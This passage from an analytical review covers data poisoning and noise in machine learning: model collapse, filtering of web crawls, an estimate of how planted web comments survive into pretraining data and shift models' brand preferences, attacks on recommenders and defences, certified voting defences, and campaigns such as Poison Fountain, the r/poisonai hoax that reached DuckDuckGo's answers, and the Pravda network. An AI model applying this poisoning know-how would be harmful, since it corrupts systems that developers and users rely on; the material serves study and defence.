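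These examples assume that each generation's data replace all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data are more likely to accumulate, since new pages do not erase the old ones. They analysed a linear model whose successors learn from its predictions with fresh random errors added. If the new data replace the old, the test error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If every generation adds an equal amount to the existing data, the error grows as

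1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and with models of images and molecules.

Accumulation works because the original data limit how far the model drifts. Their share of the collection still falls with each generation, so a developer who can train on only a fixed amount of text will use less of the original data as the collection grows. The formula assumes that each generation trains on the entire collection.

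In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues proved for a regression model that even a very small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop additional data from improving the model. A contaminated average shows how this is possible, because its squared bias does not shrink as the dataset grows. If 0.1% of the data are synthetic and their average differs from the honest average by one standard deviation of the honest data, the squared bias is one-millionth of the honest variance. The sampling variance of the average falls to that level at about a million examples. Beyond that point, collecting more of the same mixture brings little benefit, although the remaining error is tiny.

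Much of the dispute over "model collapse" comes from using one name for different outcomes. For example, a model can lose rare material while its average loss stays acceptable, or it can stop improving with more data without getting worse. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) identified eight definitions in the research literature. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that don't match how developers train models, such as discarding all real data after each generation. This is a strong objection to forecasts of inevitable breakdown, but it is less reassuring about rare subjects.

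People also choose which generated text to publish, and their choices can correct errors or add to them. An editor who checks facts before publishing adds information the model lacked. If people mostly publish the replies that please them, the next model learns from a sample biased in much the same way as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even if nobody rates a reply.

### How much of the web is AI-written

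Estimates of how much web content is AI-written depend on what counts as AI-written. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing company Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web crawl. It classified about half of the articles published in late 2024 as mostly AI-generated, and found that growth in this share had slowed by then. The search-marketing software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI-generated text on about 74% of them, but classified only 2.5% as purely AI-generated.

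Detectors misclassify both human-written and AI-generated text. Graphite reported that its detector wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written articles, and correcting for this would lower an estimate of 50% AI-generated articles to about 48%. The larger uncertainty is how well such a detector recognises text from newer models or text that people have edited.

Both figures cover newly published pages, so they don't give the share of AI text in a training set, which also contains older pages, books and code. Developers also filter and reweight what they collect. If half of the new pages are AI-written and new pages make up a tenth of the training text, AI-written new pages supply 5% of it. The share could be much higher for a subject that people began writing about only recently, because there is no older human text about it to dilute the AI text.

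## Filtering and robust training

The fourth premise of the dilution argument is that filters remove much of the bad input before a system learns from it. How much this helps depends on what else the filters remove. If noise is a share ε of the raw data, and a filter lets through a fraction b of the noise and a fraction g of everything else, the share of noise afterwards is

εb / (εb + (1 − ε)g)

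Suppose 5% of the raw data is noise and the filter keeps half of the good data. If the filter lets through 1% of the noise, noise makes up 0.1% of what remains. If it lets through 40% of the noise, noise still makes up 4% of what remains, even though the filter has removed most of the noise.

Other defences leave bad input in the data and try to limit its effect on training.

### From web page to training text

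Much of the text that open language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the readable text from each page and discard menus and code. Rules then reject pages from blocked sites and pages with unusual lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps pages in the language the developers want, a quality classifier scores those pages, and deduplication removes copies. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining text in a cleaner style.

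Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text planted on the web ends up in a training set after crawling and filtering, which they call the inclusion probability. They used copies of pages from a December 2025 crawl rather than posting on real sites. They replaced readers' comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

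| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 28 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 13 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%, or about 13 documents per 10,000 attempts. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

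Most of the loss occurs at the start, because only 3.4% of pages have comments. On those pages, a planted comment survives about 4% of the time. The 3.4% includes pages where only account holders can comment. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account, which would lower the estimate for anonymous posting to about 0.03%.

The filters also removed honest comments at nearly the same rate. They rejected 94.5% of pages with planted comments and 92.8% of pages with the original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. By the formula above, filters with those pass rates would only reduce a 5% share of planted comments to about 3.9%. The filters score whole documents, and a short comment hardly changes a page's score.

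For a backdoor, the number of surviving documents matters more than their share. In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough, and getting that many into the corpus at this inclusion probability would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. But the 250 documents in those experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of 38 words would contain only about 12,500, so the estimate of 190,000 attempts is probably too low.

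They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. Reaching 0.13% would take an attempt on every page in the crawl, and each affected page would contain one short comment among other text.

### Crude noise and fluent falsehood

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them. Browsers fill most slots only after a page loads, and the crawler saves the page before then. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction cannot read. Developers get this protection without doing anything, but it results from how advertising networks deliver their content, not from any filter.

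The researchers then tested rewriting by having a small OpenAI model rephrase pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| The trigger for harmful replies | 6.7% |
| The harmful replies themselves | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

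Rewriting removed almost all the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Paraphrasing tends to drop random characters, but a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false. The quality classifier similarly passed a page with a fluent comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. Curation therefore supports the dilution argument well for garbled text, but only weakly for readable falsehoods.

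Graf and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. Another language model revised the comments over several rounds, with feedback each time on whether they had survived, but their survival rate did not rise significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because the original comments already survived almost as often as honest ones, so better wording could not have helped much.

These filters remove much legitimate text, and rewriting also requires running a language model over the whole corpus. The estimates come from one open pipeline, and large developers may crawl and filter differently. Some websites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could more easily make up a large share of the data for languages with little text online.

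### What the surviving comments did to models

To measure the effect of comments that get through, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens and always favoured the same side of a comparison, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring that side than to the same statement with the names swapped. They repeated the test after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers), which used no planted text. The table shows the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

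| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1% planted | After tuning: 0.001% / 0.01% / 0.1% planted | Part of the 0.1% effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 / 9.5 / 18.6 | 1.8 / 5.5 / 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 / 16.0 / 20.1 | 3.1 / 5.3 / 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 / 15.1 / 19.6 | 4.2 / 2.9 / 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 / 17.6 / 20.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 / 0.9 | 4% |
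| 1.3 billion | 11.2 / 18.7 / 19.0 | 2.3 / 3.3 / 2.6 | 14% |

In the largest model, cutting the share of planted text a hundredfold reduced the effect measured before tuning by less than half. At the smallest share, 0.001%, the effect was nearly four times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. The larger models also trained on more text, so that share amounted to about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

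The number of planted tokens explains some of these results better than their share does. About 260,000 planted tokens raised the preference by 9.5 points in the smallest model, and about 280,000 raised it by 11.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model, where their share was a tenth as large. The match is approximate, since 600,000 tokens had more effect on the 150-million-parameter model than 520,000 had on the largest, but it fits the earlier finding that numbers matter most where there is little competing honest text.

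Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models, although it wasn't designed as a defence. The remaining 1 to 3 points could be chance, since there were only 60 test comparisons and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. Developers can't rely on tuning to do this every time. In the pretraining experiments by Zhang, Rando and their colleagues, chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters still favoured the planted side after two further stages of training.

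### Finding fake profiles

Recommenders receive clicks and ratings instead of prose, so their operators look for suspicious accounts. A simple detector computes a few numbers for each account, such as how many items it has rated and how far its ratings are from the average, and removes the accounts that stand out. Other detectors learn from known fake accounts. The RandomBots of 2004 would be easy to catch because each rated every film on the site.

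Later fake profiles are much harder to find. Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, plotted a recommender's internal representations of its users and found fakes from two newer attacks scattered among the real users. They suggest this is because most people rate very few items, so the system has little information to tell users apart. A detector strict enough to catch most fakes would also remove real users.

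*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences against fake profiles that promoted unpopular items. The table shows the results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places. Without an attack, none of the promoted items appeared in anyone's top 50 recommendations.

| Defence | Recall in the top 20 without an attack | Users shown a promoted item: random profiles | Users shown a promoted item: optimised profiles |
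|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35% | 0.148% | 0.246% |
| Detection (GraphRfi) | 10.43% | 0.159% | 0.206% |
| Standard adversarial training (APR) | 13.06% | 0.201% | 0.261% |
| Personalised adversarial training (PamaCF) | 13.48% | 0.070% | 0.079% |

Detection had little effect on the promoted items and lowered ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to detectors mistaking real users for fakes. They write that detectors do well against random profiles, which resemble their training examples, but GraphRfi shows no such benefit here. Random profiles also did little harm to the system as a whole, reducing recall only from 11.35% to 11.31% without any defence, which is within the variation between runs.

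### Training against disturbances

Adversarial training does not try to identify fake users. Fake profiles do their damage by changing the lists of numbers that describe users and items, so the operator trains the recommender to rank well even when those lists change slightly. At each step, the algorithm finds the small disturbance Δ that increases the loss most, then minimises

L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ)

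where Θ stands for all the lists, L is the ordinary loss and λ sets how much the disturbed version counts. PamaCF, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, allows larger disturbances for users whose lists contain larger numbers, because those users' recommendations can withstand more.

On average across the tests, PamaCF cut attack success by 44% to 50% compared with the best rival defence, depending on the measure. It also improved recommendations when there was no attack. This gain is unusual because adversarial training in image recognition often reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Standard adversarial training protected less consistently. It did nothing against the two attacks in the table, but it cut the success of another optimised attack on the same data from 0.201% to 0.034%.

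The main drawback is the extra computation, because every step requires finding a disturbance and calculating the loss a second time. Operators also have to tune the size of the disturbances, since accuracy falls if they are too large. Two of the four attacks used optimised profiles, but the attackers had no access to the recommender's design or parameters. The tests therefore do not show how PamaCF would perform against an attacker who designed profiles to defeat it.

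Robust matrix factorisation changes the loss instead. Ordinary matrix factorisation minimises squared error, so a few ratings far from the prediction can have a large influence. The trimmed version that Xu and colleagues describe ignores a fixed percentage of ratings, those with the largest errors. Suppose 40 people honestly give a film two stars and 10 fake accounts give it five, so the average is 2.6. Dropping the 20% of ratings that fit worst removes all the fakes and returns the average to 2.

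With 60 fake accounts, the same rule makes the error worse. The five-star ratings are now the majority, so the rule drops 20 of the honest ones and the average rises from 3.8 to 4.25. Trimming can also remove honest minority opinions. If eight people love a film and two hate it, trimming drops the two low ratings first because they fit worst.

Xu and colleagues propose a defence that acts when a user asks for recommendations. The system finds the other users most similar to that user, briefly retrains a copy of the model on their data, makes its recommendations and then discards the changes. They report that this substantially reduced the promotion of target items on four datasets without lowering accuracy. In their tests, about 3% of users were fake, and the attacker knew all the data and the model's parameters, though not necessarily the defence.

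This method adds a short round of training to each request. It also assumes that fakes are even rarer among a user's neighbours than among users in general. This assumption is doubtful for people with unusual tastes, who have few close neighbours.

### Treating surprising clicks as noise

Denoising tries to find individual clicks that do not reflect a real preference. Most current methods follow an idea from *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020). If a model gives a recorded click a low probability, the click has a high loss and is more likely to have been a mistake. One version of the method, T-CE, drops clicks whose loss exceeds a threshold. Another, R-CE, gives each click a weight of

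ŷᵅ

where ŷ is the probability the model gave to the click and α sets the strength of the denoising. When α is 0, every click counts equally.

Filtering and robust training can help against scattered accidental clicks, which are hard for a model to predict. They should help less against directed errors, because a model learns to predict any mistake that enough people make. They can also make deliberate promotion more effective. In the Gowalla tests by Zhang and colleagues, the denoising method StDenoise raised the success of random fake profiles from 0.148% to 0.200% and that of optimised ones from 0.246% to 0.355%.

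Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?*, questioned whether the published gains from denoising are real. They tested six denoising methods with four recommenders on three datasets, in 73 configurations, and no method was consistently best. Denoising was essentially ineffective on Adressa, a news-reading dataset in which about 61% of clicks counted as noise because they lasted less than ten seconds. A model trained mostly on such clicks may learn to predict them better than the genuine ones.

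Researchers usually decide when to stop training by keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss on a validation set. That set contains noise but the test set does not, so the chosen version may be the one that predicts noise best. When Zeng and colleagues removed the 20% of validation clicks with the highest loss, a model trained without denoising matched or beat the denoising methods in some settings.

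Two later studies illustrate the inconsistency. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested some of the same methods with the same recommender, GMF (a form of matrix factorisation), on Yelp datasets of the same size. The table shows the change in top-50 recall compared with no denoising.

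| Method | Liu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| R-CE | −15% | +1% |
| T-CE | −12% | +3% |
| DeCA | −54% | −21% |
| UDT | +33% | −5% |

The two studies would lead an operator to opposite decisions about adopting UDT. In each study, the newly proposed method generally did best.

These studies count low ratings or very short visits as noise. This makes it possible to test on clean data, but these signals only roughly indicate what people wanted. For example, someone who finished a film and gave it two stars still chose to watch it.

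### When an unusual taste looks like a mistake

A click can also have a high loss because the training data contains few clicks like it. Zeng and colleagues trained a recommender on Yelp and found that, early in training, genuine clicks on rarely chosen businesses could have higher losses than false clicks. A method that treats high loss as a sign of noise would then discount those genuine clicks.

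Suppose 80% of genuine clicks go to popular items, which the model predicts with a probability of 0.9, and 20% go to rare items, which it predicts with a probability of 0.05. With α at 0.2, a click on a popular item has a weight of 0.98 and a click on a rare item has a weight of 0.55. Denoising therefore increases the total weight of clicks on popular items from four times that of clicks on rare items to about seven times. Zeng and colleagues prove that denoising always shifts weight towards popular items if losses are generally higher for rare ones.

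Their experiments with three datasets and three recommenders fit this account. Denoising often reduced the number of different items recommended across all users, and it spread attention less evenly among those items. People who like rare items and people who make them are probably harmed most.

The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, Popularity-Aware Denoising (PAD), applies full denoising only to the most popular items. The weight becomes

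(1 − s) + sŷᵅ

where s is 1 for the most popular item and falls towards 0 as popularity declines. In the example, if a rare item has 1% of the top item's popularity and s is the square root of that figure, or 0.1, its weight rises from 0.55 to 0.95. Popular items then supply about 4.1 times as much evidence, close to the original ratio.

On Yelp, PAD raised GMF's recall in the top 50 from 8.6% without denoising to 9.7%. With LightGCN, however, every denoising method did worse than no denoising, and even PAD reduced recall from 12.2% to 11.4%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out some noise by combining evidence from neighbouring users and items. They did not repeat the runs with different seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

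Weighting clicks by user could make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues' method calculates the average loss of each user and each item, and gives less weight to all clicks from users with high averages. It can identify people who click aimlessly, and it raised GMF's top-50 recall on a MovieLens dataset from 39.7% to 43.4%, averaged over five runs. But a devoted fan of silent westerns may also have a high average loss, and then even their clicks on ordinary films would count for less.

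Another approach keeps every click and corrects for the errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix*, estimate how often each true preference leads to each recorded response. In the earlier spam example, lopsided errors made a true spam share of 60% look like 46%. If the operator knows that users miss 30% of spam and wrongly report 10% of legitimate mail, it can find the true share p by solving 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.46, which gives 60%.

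The noise rates are hard to find, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that one noisy record per case is not enough to determine them without further assumptions. Their method starts from predictions the model is already confident about, which may be scarce for people with unusual tastes. They report that it handles noise better than methods that discard clicks. They created artificial noise by changing ratings according to fixed rules, which does not test the method against an adversary who reacts to the correction.

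### Separate models and a vote

The defences described so far are not guaranteed to work against a new attack. Levine and Feizi (2020) provide such a guarantee for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They divide the training data into k parts that share no examples, train a separate model on each part and classify each test case by a vote among the models.

Each inserted example enters only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If 1,000 models vote 600 to 400, the lead is 200, and overturning it takes about 100 inserted examples. This guarantee holds whatever the examples contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not work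 on a model trained without poisoned data.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST's handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10's photographs. The difference comes largely from how much data each model needs. Withstanding 500 insertions requires a lead of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 models, so each model can have no more than about 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. That can be enough to learn digits, but it is far too few to learn to recognise animals and vehicles in photographs.

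The same reasoning limits the share of bad data that voting can withstand. If each model needs n examples, a dataset of N examples supports N/n models, and even a unanimous vote tolerates only about N/(2n) inserted examples. That is 1/(2n) of the data, or 0.05% if each model needs 1,000 examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do much better against a worst-case attacker, but it relies on a conjecture that it does not prove in general. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models.

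Voting therefore suits a few carefully made poisons but offers no guarantee against a flood of random noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that such methods assume the poisoned examples are a small share of the dataset. A flood puts bad examples in every part of the data, so under the guarantee every vote could be lost. The flood may still do little harm. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks with 100 random labels for every clean one, far more noise than any voting guarantee could cover, and the networks still recognised most digits.

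Splitting the training data among models would be impractical for a large language model. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 planted documents would take at least 500 models. If they shared the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, each would get about 520 million, too few to train a good model of that size. Splitting a recommender's users would similarly worsen recommendations for people with minority tastes. If only five people share a taste, most of 500 models would have no data from any of them.

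### Account limits, rate limits and provenance

Operators can also limit how much input arrives. Graf and colleagues suggest that websites require accounts for comments, limit how often each account can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Because the inclusion rates at each stage multiply, halving the number of pages open to planted comments would halve the number of those comments that reach the training data.

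Graf and colleagues also suggest that developers use provenance (where each piece of text came from). A developer could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the article. It could also give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. All of these measures would lose some honest text, such as a reader's correction of a mistaken article. They did not test any of the measures, with ordinary comments or against an attacker who adapts.

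A cap on ratings per account can greatly reduce the number of ratings that bots add to a recommender. Each of Lam and Riedl's 100 RandomBots rated 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. If the operator had capped every account at 134 ratings, the bots could have supplied only 13,400 ratings instead of about 340,000. The cap would also have discarded honest ratings from the site's most active members.

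An attacker could supply the same number of ratings under the cap by using about 2,500 bots instead of 100. This would be more expensive, and easier to notice if the attacker registered them all at once. The cap would have no effect on 2,500 real people who each rated 134 films at random.

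## Mass campaigns and floods against deployed systems

Several groups have tried to flood live systems with false or meaningless input, and other floods were not meant to do harm. Organisers can count their posts and journalists can find a bad answer, but neither measures the effect on the system's overall behaviour. Measuring that requires knowing how much of the material entered the system, what changed, and whether the change came through training or through retrieval at answer time.

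| Campaign or flood | What people attempted | What entered the system | What changed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Damage language models with faulty code | Unknown | No measured change | Training, if it works |
| r/poisonai | Make AI systems repeat absurd claims | A fake news article that repeated a forum joke | Answers about one false story | Retrieval |
| Pravda network | Spread pro-Russian claims, perhaps through chatbots | Articles that chatbots cited | Answers about particular claims, at a disputed rate | Retrieval; training unproven |
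| TrackMeNot and AdNauseam | Hide one person's interests | Fake searches and advert clicks | Some personal profiles | The user's own record |
| AI-generated music | Publish songs, often to collect royalties | A third of new uploads to Deezer | Very little listening | The catalogue |

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain began in January 2026 with the stated aim of inflicting "damage on machine intelligence systems". In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) reports an anonymous member's claim that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. The project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to its computer code, which contains logic errors and other bugs.

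Supporters hope to serve crawlers a terabyte of this text per day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, nearly as much as Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model. But the target is for text sent to crawlers, and a developer who identifies the source can discard all of it.

Suppose a developer's raw crawl has 100 trillion tokens and includes one full day of the project's output, or 0.25%. If a filter lets through 1% of the faulty code and half of everything else, the project's share falls to 0.005%. If the bugs are subtle enough that the faulty code passes as often as other text, the share stays at 0.25%. The project's share of code alone would be higher, about one token in 20 if other code makes up 5% of the crawl. Unlike gibberish, faulty code also competes with correct code, because it appears in the same contexts.

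Developers can run code, which gives it a protection that most prose lacks. They can discard programs that fail tests and train a model further on tasks that reward only working programs. Tests will miss some bugs, though, and much of the code on the web has no tests.

No one has publicly compared a model trained on this material with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many website owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily remove the material. The 250-document result concerned a backdoor, so it does not show that such a flood would work.

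*Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that generates fake text for crawlers in the hope of making mass scraping uneconomic. If half the pages a crawler fetches are nonsense, each useful page costs twice as much to collect, even if filters then remove all the nonsense. The program could therefore succeed without changing any model. Its users can see in their server logs how many pages a crawler took, but not whether any of those pages reached a training set.

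### How a search engine reported the president's death

The Reddit forum r/poisonai started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. Members post absurd claims as fact, for example that blue whales are orange, so that AI systems will repeat them. A favourite claim was that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In a later version, he had infected Donald Trump, who supposedly died on 7 June.

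On 25 June, Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported that DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results were presenting the story as news. Trump and Vance were both alive. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited an article from the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. According to Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit*, WKNA49 appears to imitate a local newsroom and publish automated content, some of it copied directly from the forum's jokes. The Brave browser's AI assistant also repeated the story.

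The joke went from Reddit to a fake news site, and from there into a search result. This is how DuckDuckGo's Search Assist normally works. According to the company's help pages, it scans the web, writes a short answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. DuckDuckGo admitted that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the result.

The dates also make training a very unlikely explanation. The report of the false answer came only 18 days after the supposed death. Dellinger lists the outside models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools, and at least two of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before the forum existed.

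Even so, some accounts treat the case as poisoned training. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) blames poisoned training data, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) says the language model absorbed the posts. A similar confusion appears in the title of Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and ranked himself first. Leading chatbots repeated his claim in less than 24 hours, much too soon for a new training run.

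The story that got through was also far from random. In *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*, Mirchandani (2026) calls it coordinated misinformation, and dozens of posts on the forum had repeated the claim about Vance. Few honest pages addressed whether the president had died of rabies, so one article could dominate the search. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that a group can influence what an AI presents about a topic without publishing much on it. He compared this to companies' efforts to get their brands into AI answers.

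The forum's posts may still enter future training data. If each of 45,000 members wrote ten posts of 50 tokens, the total would be 22.5 million tokens, or 0.00015% of a corpus of 15 trillion. A developer could exclude the forum by name, but this would not exclude copies of its posts on other sites. Press coverage also works against the hoax, because every article about it adds text that identifies the claim as false. To look for an effect, a researcher could turn off web search and ask models trained after June 2026 about the forum's claims and about equally absurd claims that nobody had posted, then compare the answers.

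Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the forum because its content is clearly satire. By August the forum had 46,000 members, only slightly more than in June, so the publicity does not seem to have attracted many new people.

### Whether poisoning works as protest

Supporters see data poisoning as a form of collective action. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares it to the Montgomery bus boycott and to workplace sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls. An anonymous member of Poison Fountain argues that regulation can no longer stop a technology that has spread worldwide. In *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of the project, one commenter proposed a milder purpose, which was to give real data to companies that pay for it and poisoned data to those that take it without paying. Another replied that the project's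 own site reads as a plain attempt to fight AI.

Critics doubt that poisoning puts pressure on the right people. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate AI systems fairly easily but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to floods of machine-generated text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that developers filter their data and that poisoning may harm other people.

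Poison that filters remove harms nobody, but both objections can hold if the poison fails on well-covered subjects and succeeds on obscure ones. A company would then barely notice a change in average quality, while someone asking about a rare illness might get a false answer. The supporters' comparison with a boycott is weakest here. A boycott costs the company money in proportion to the number of people who join, whereas the DuckDuckGo hoax caused the company some embarrassment and led to a correction.

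### The Pravda network and two audits

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network writes nothing itself and instead collects content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers at the American Sunlight Project coined the phrase "LLM grooming" for the network's potential intent to publish in bulk so that language models pick up its claims. The Decoder noted that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which could mean that the sites are meant for machines or just that they are unpopular.

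In March 2025, the news-rating company NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez tested 15 false stories that a Moscow-based news network had spread. For each story, they gave every chatbot a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a request of the kind a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to articles from the network.

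An academic audit later that year produced a very different figure. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. About 5% repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure claims that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers blamed gaps in the available sources and recommended more trustworthy reporting on neglected subjects. They called their audit preliminary and narrow.

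In one audit, 12% of answers linked to the network, and in the other 8% did, so the results differ mainly in how often chatbots repeated its claims. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of that gap. If chatbots repeated a claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading questions and 60% to a propagandist's requests, the average would be 33%, more than three times the rate for someone who asked neutrally. The audits also covered different chatbots at different times, and developers may have responded to the first audit.

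The reported rate of false claims also depends on how answers are scored. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* gives the full counts from another NewsGuard audit, which covered a different Russian network. Of 570 answers, 152 stated a false claim as fact, 29 repeated one with a caution, 245 debunked one and 144 avoided the question. NewsGuard reported a rate of 31.75%, which includes the cautious answers. Without them, the rate is 27%. With them included but the 144 evasions left out, it is 42%.

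Both audits tested too few stories to give precise rates. If the rate varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over 15 stories has a standard error of about 5 points, however many chatbots answer each prompt. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain the gap between 33% and 5%, but it could easily produce a change from 33% to 38%.

Neither audit measured the network's own effect. The network copies claims from state media and influencers, so a chatbot could find many of them elsewhere even if the network did not exist. A better test would compare claims the network copied with similar claims from the same sources that it happened to leave out.

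Accounts also differ on whether the network's articles reach chatbots' answers through web search or training data. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data", and links in the answers support this. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes the same results to training data. Some of the articles may well be in training sets, but an audit of chatbots that can search the web cannot separate the two routes. Running the same prompts with and without search would be a first step toward separating them.

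Missing sources and deliberate flooding can both explain why chatbots repeat the network's claims. If a search finds 20 articles from the network and none from anyone else, the chatbot repeats the claim because the network has filled a gap left by other sources. The same 20 articles would have much less effect on a subject with thousands of honest ones. The audits deliberately asked about claims the network had spread, so their rates apply only to such questions. If one question in 10,000 touched on these claims and chatbots got a third of those wrong, these errors would make up about 0.003% of all answers.

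### Fake searches and fake clicks

Some people add noise to their own records to protect their privacy. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in 2006, sends made-up queries to search engines in the background so that the user's real ones are harder to pick out. Howe and Nissenbaum later built AdNauseam with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv. It hides adverts from the user and automatically clicks on them. Its makers present it as both a disguise and a protest against tracking.

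Random queries hide a single search better than they hide a lasting interest. Suppose someone searches for a disease six times in a month, and the extension adds 1,000 queries drawn at random from 10,000 subjects. Each subject would then get about 0.1 fake queries on average. The chance of six or more fake queries about that disease is about one in a billion, so the search engine's operator can safely conclude that the interest is real.

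In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena (2010) tested whether standard classifiers could tell TrackMeNot's fake queries from real ones. They mixed the fake queries with real search histories from logs that AOL had released, and trained the classifiers on each user's earlier searches. The classifiers recovered about half of the real queries while mistaking almost none of the fake ones for real. A search engine that kept only the queries labelled real would lose data about these users but take in very little noise. Today's classifiers are much stronger, but a language model could also write more convincing fake queries.

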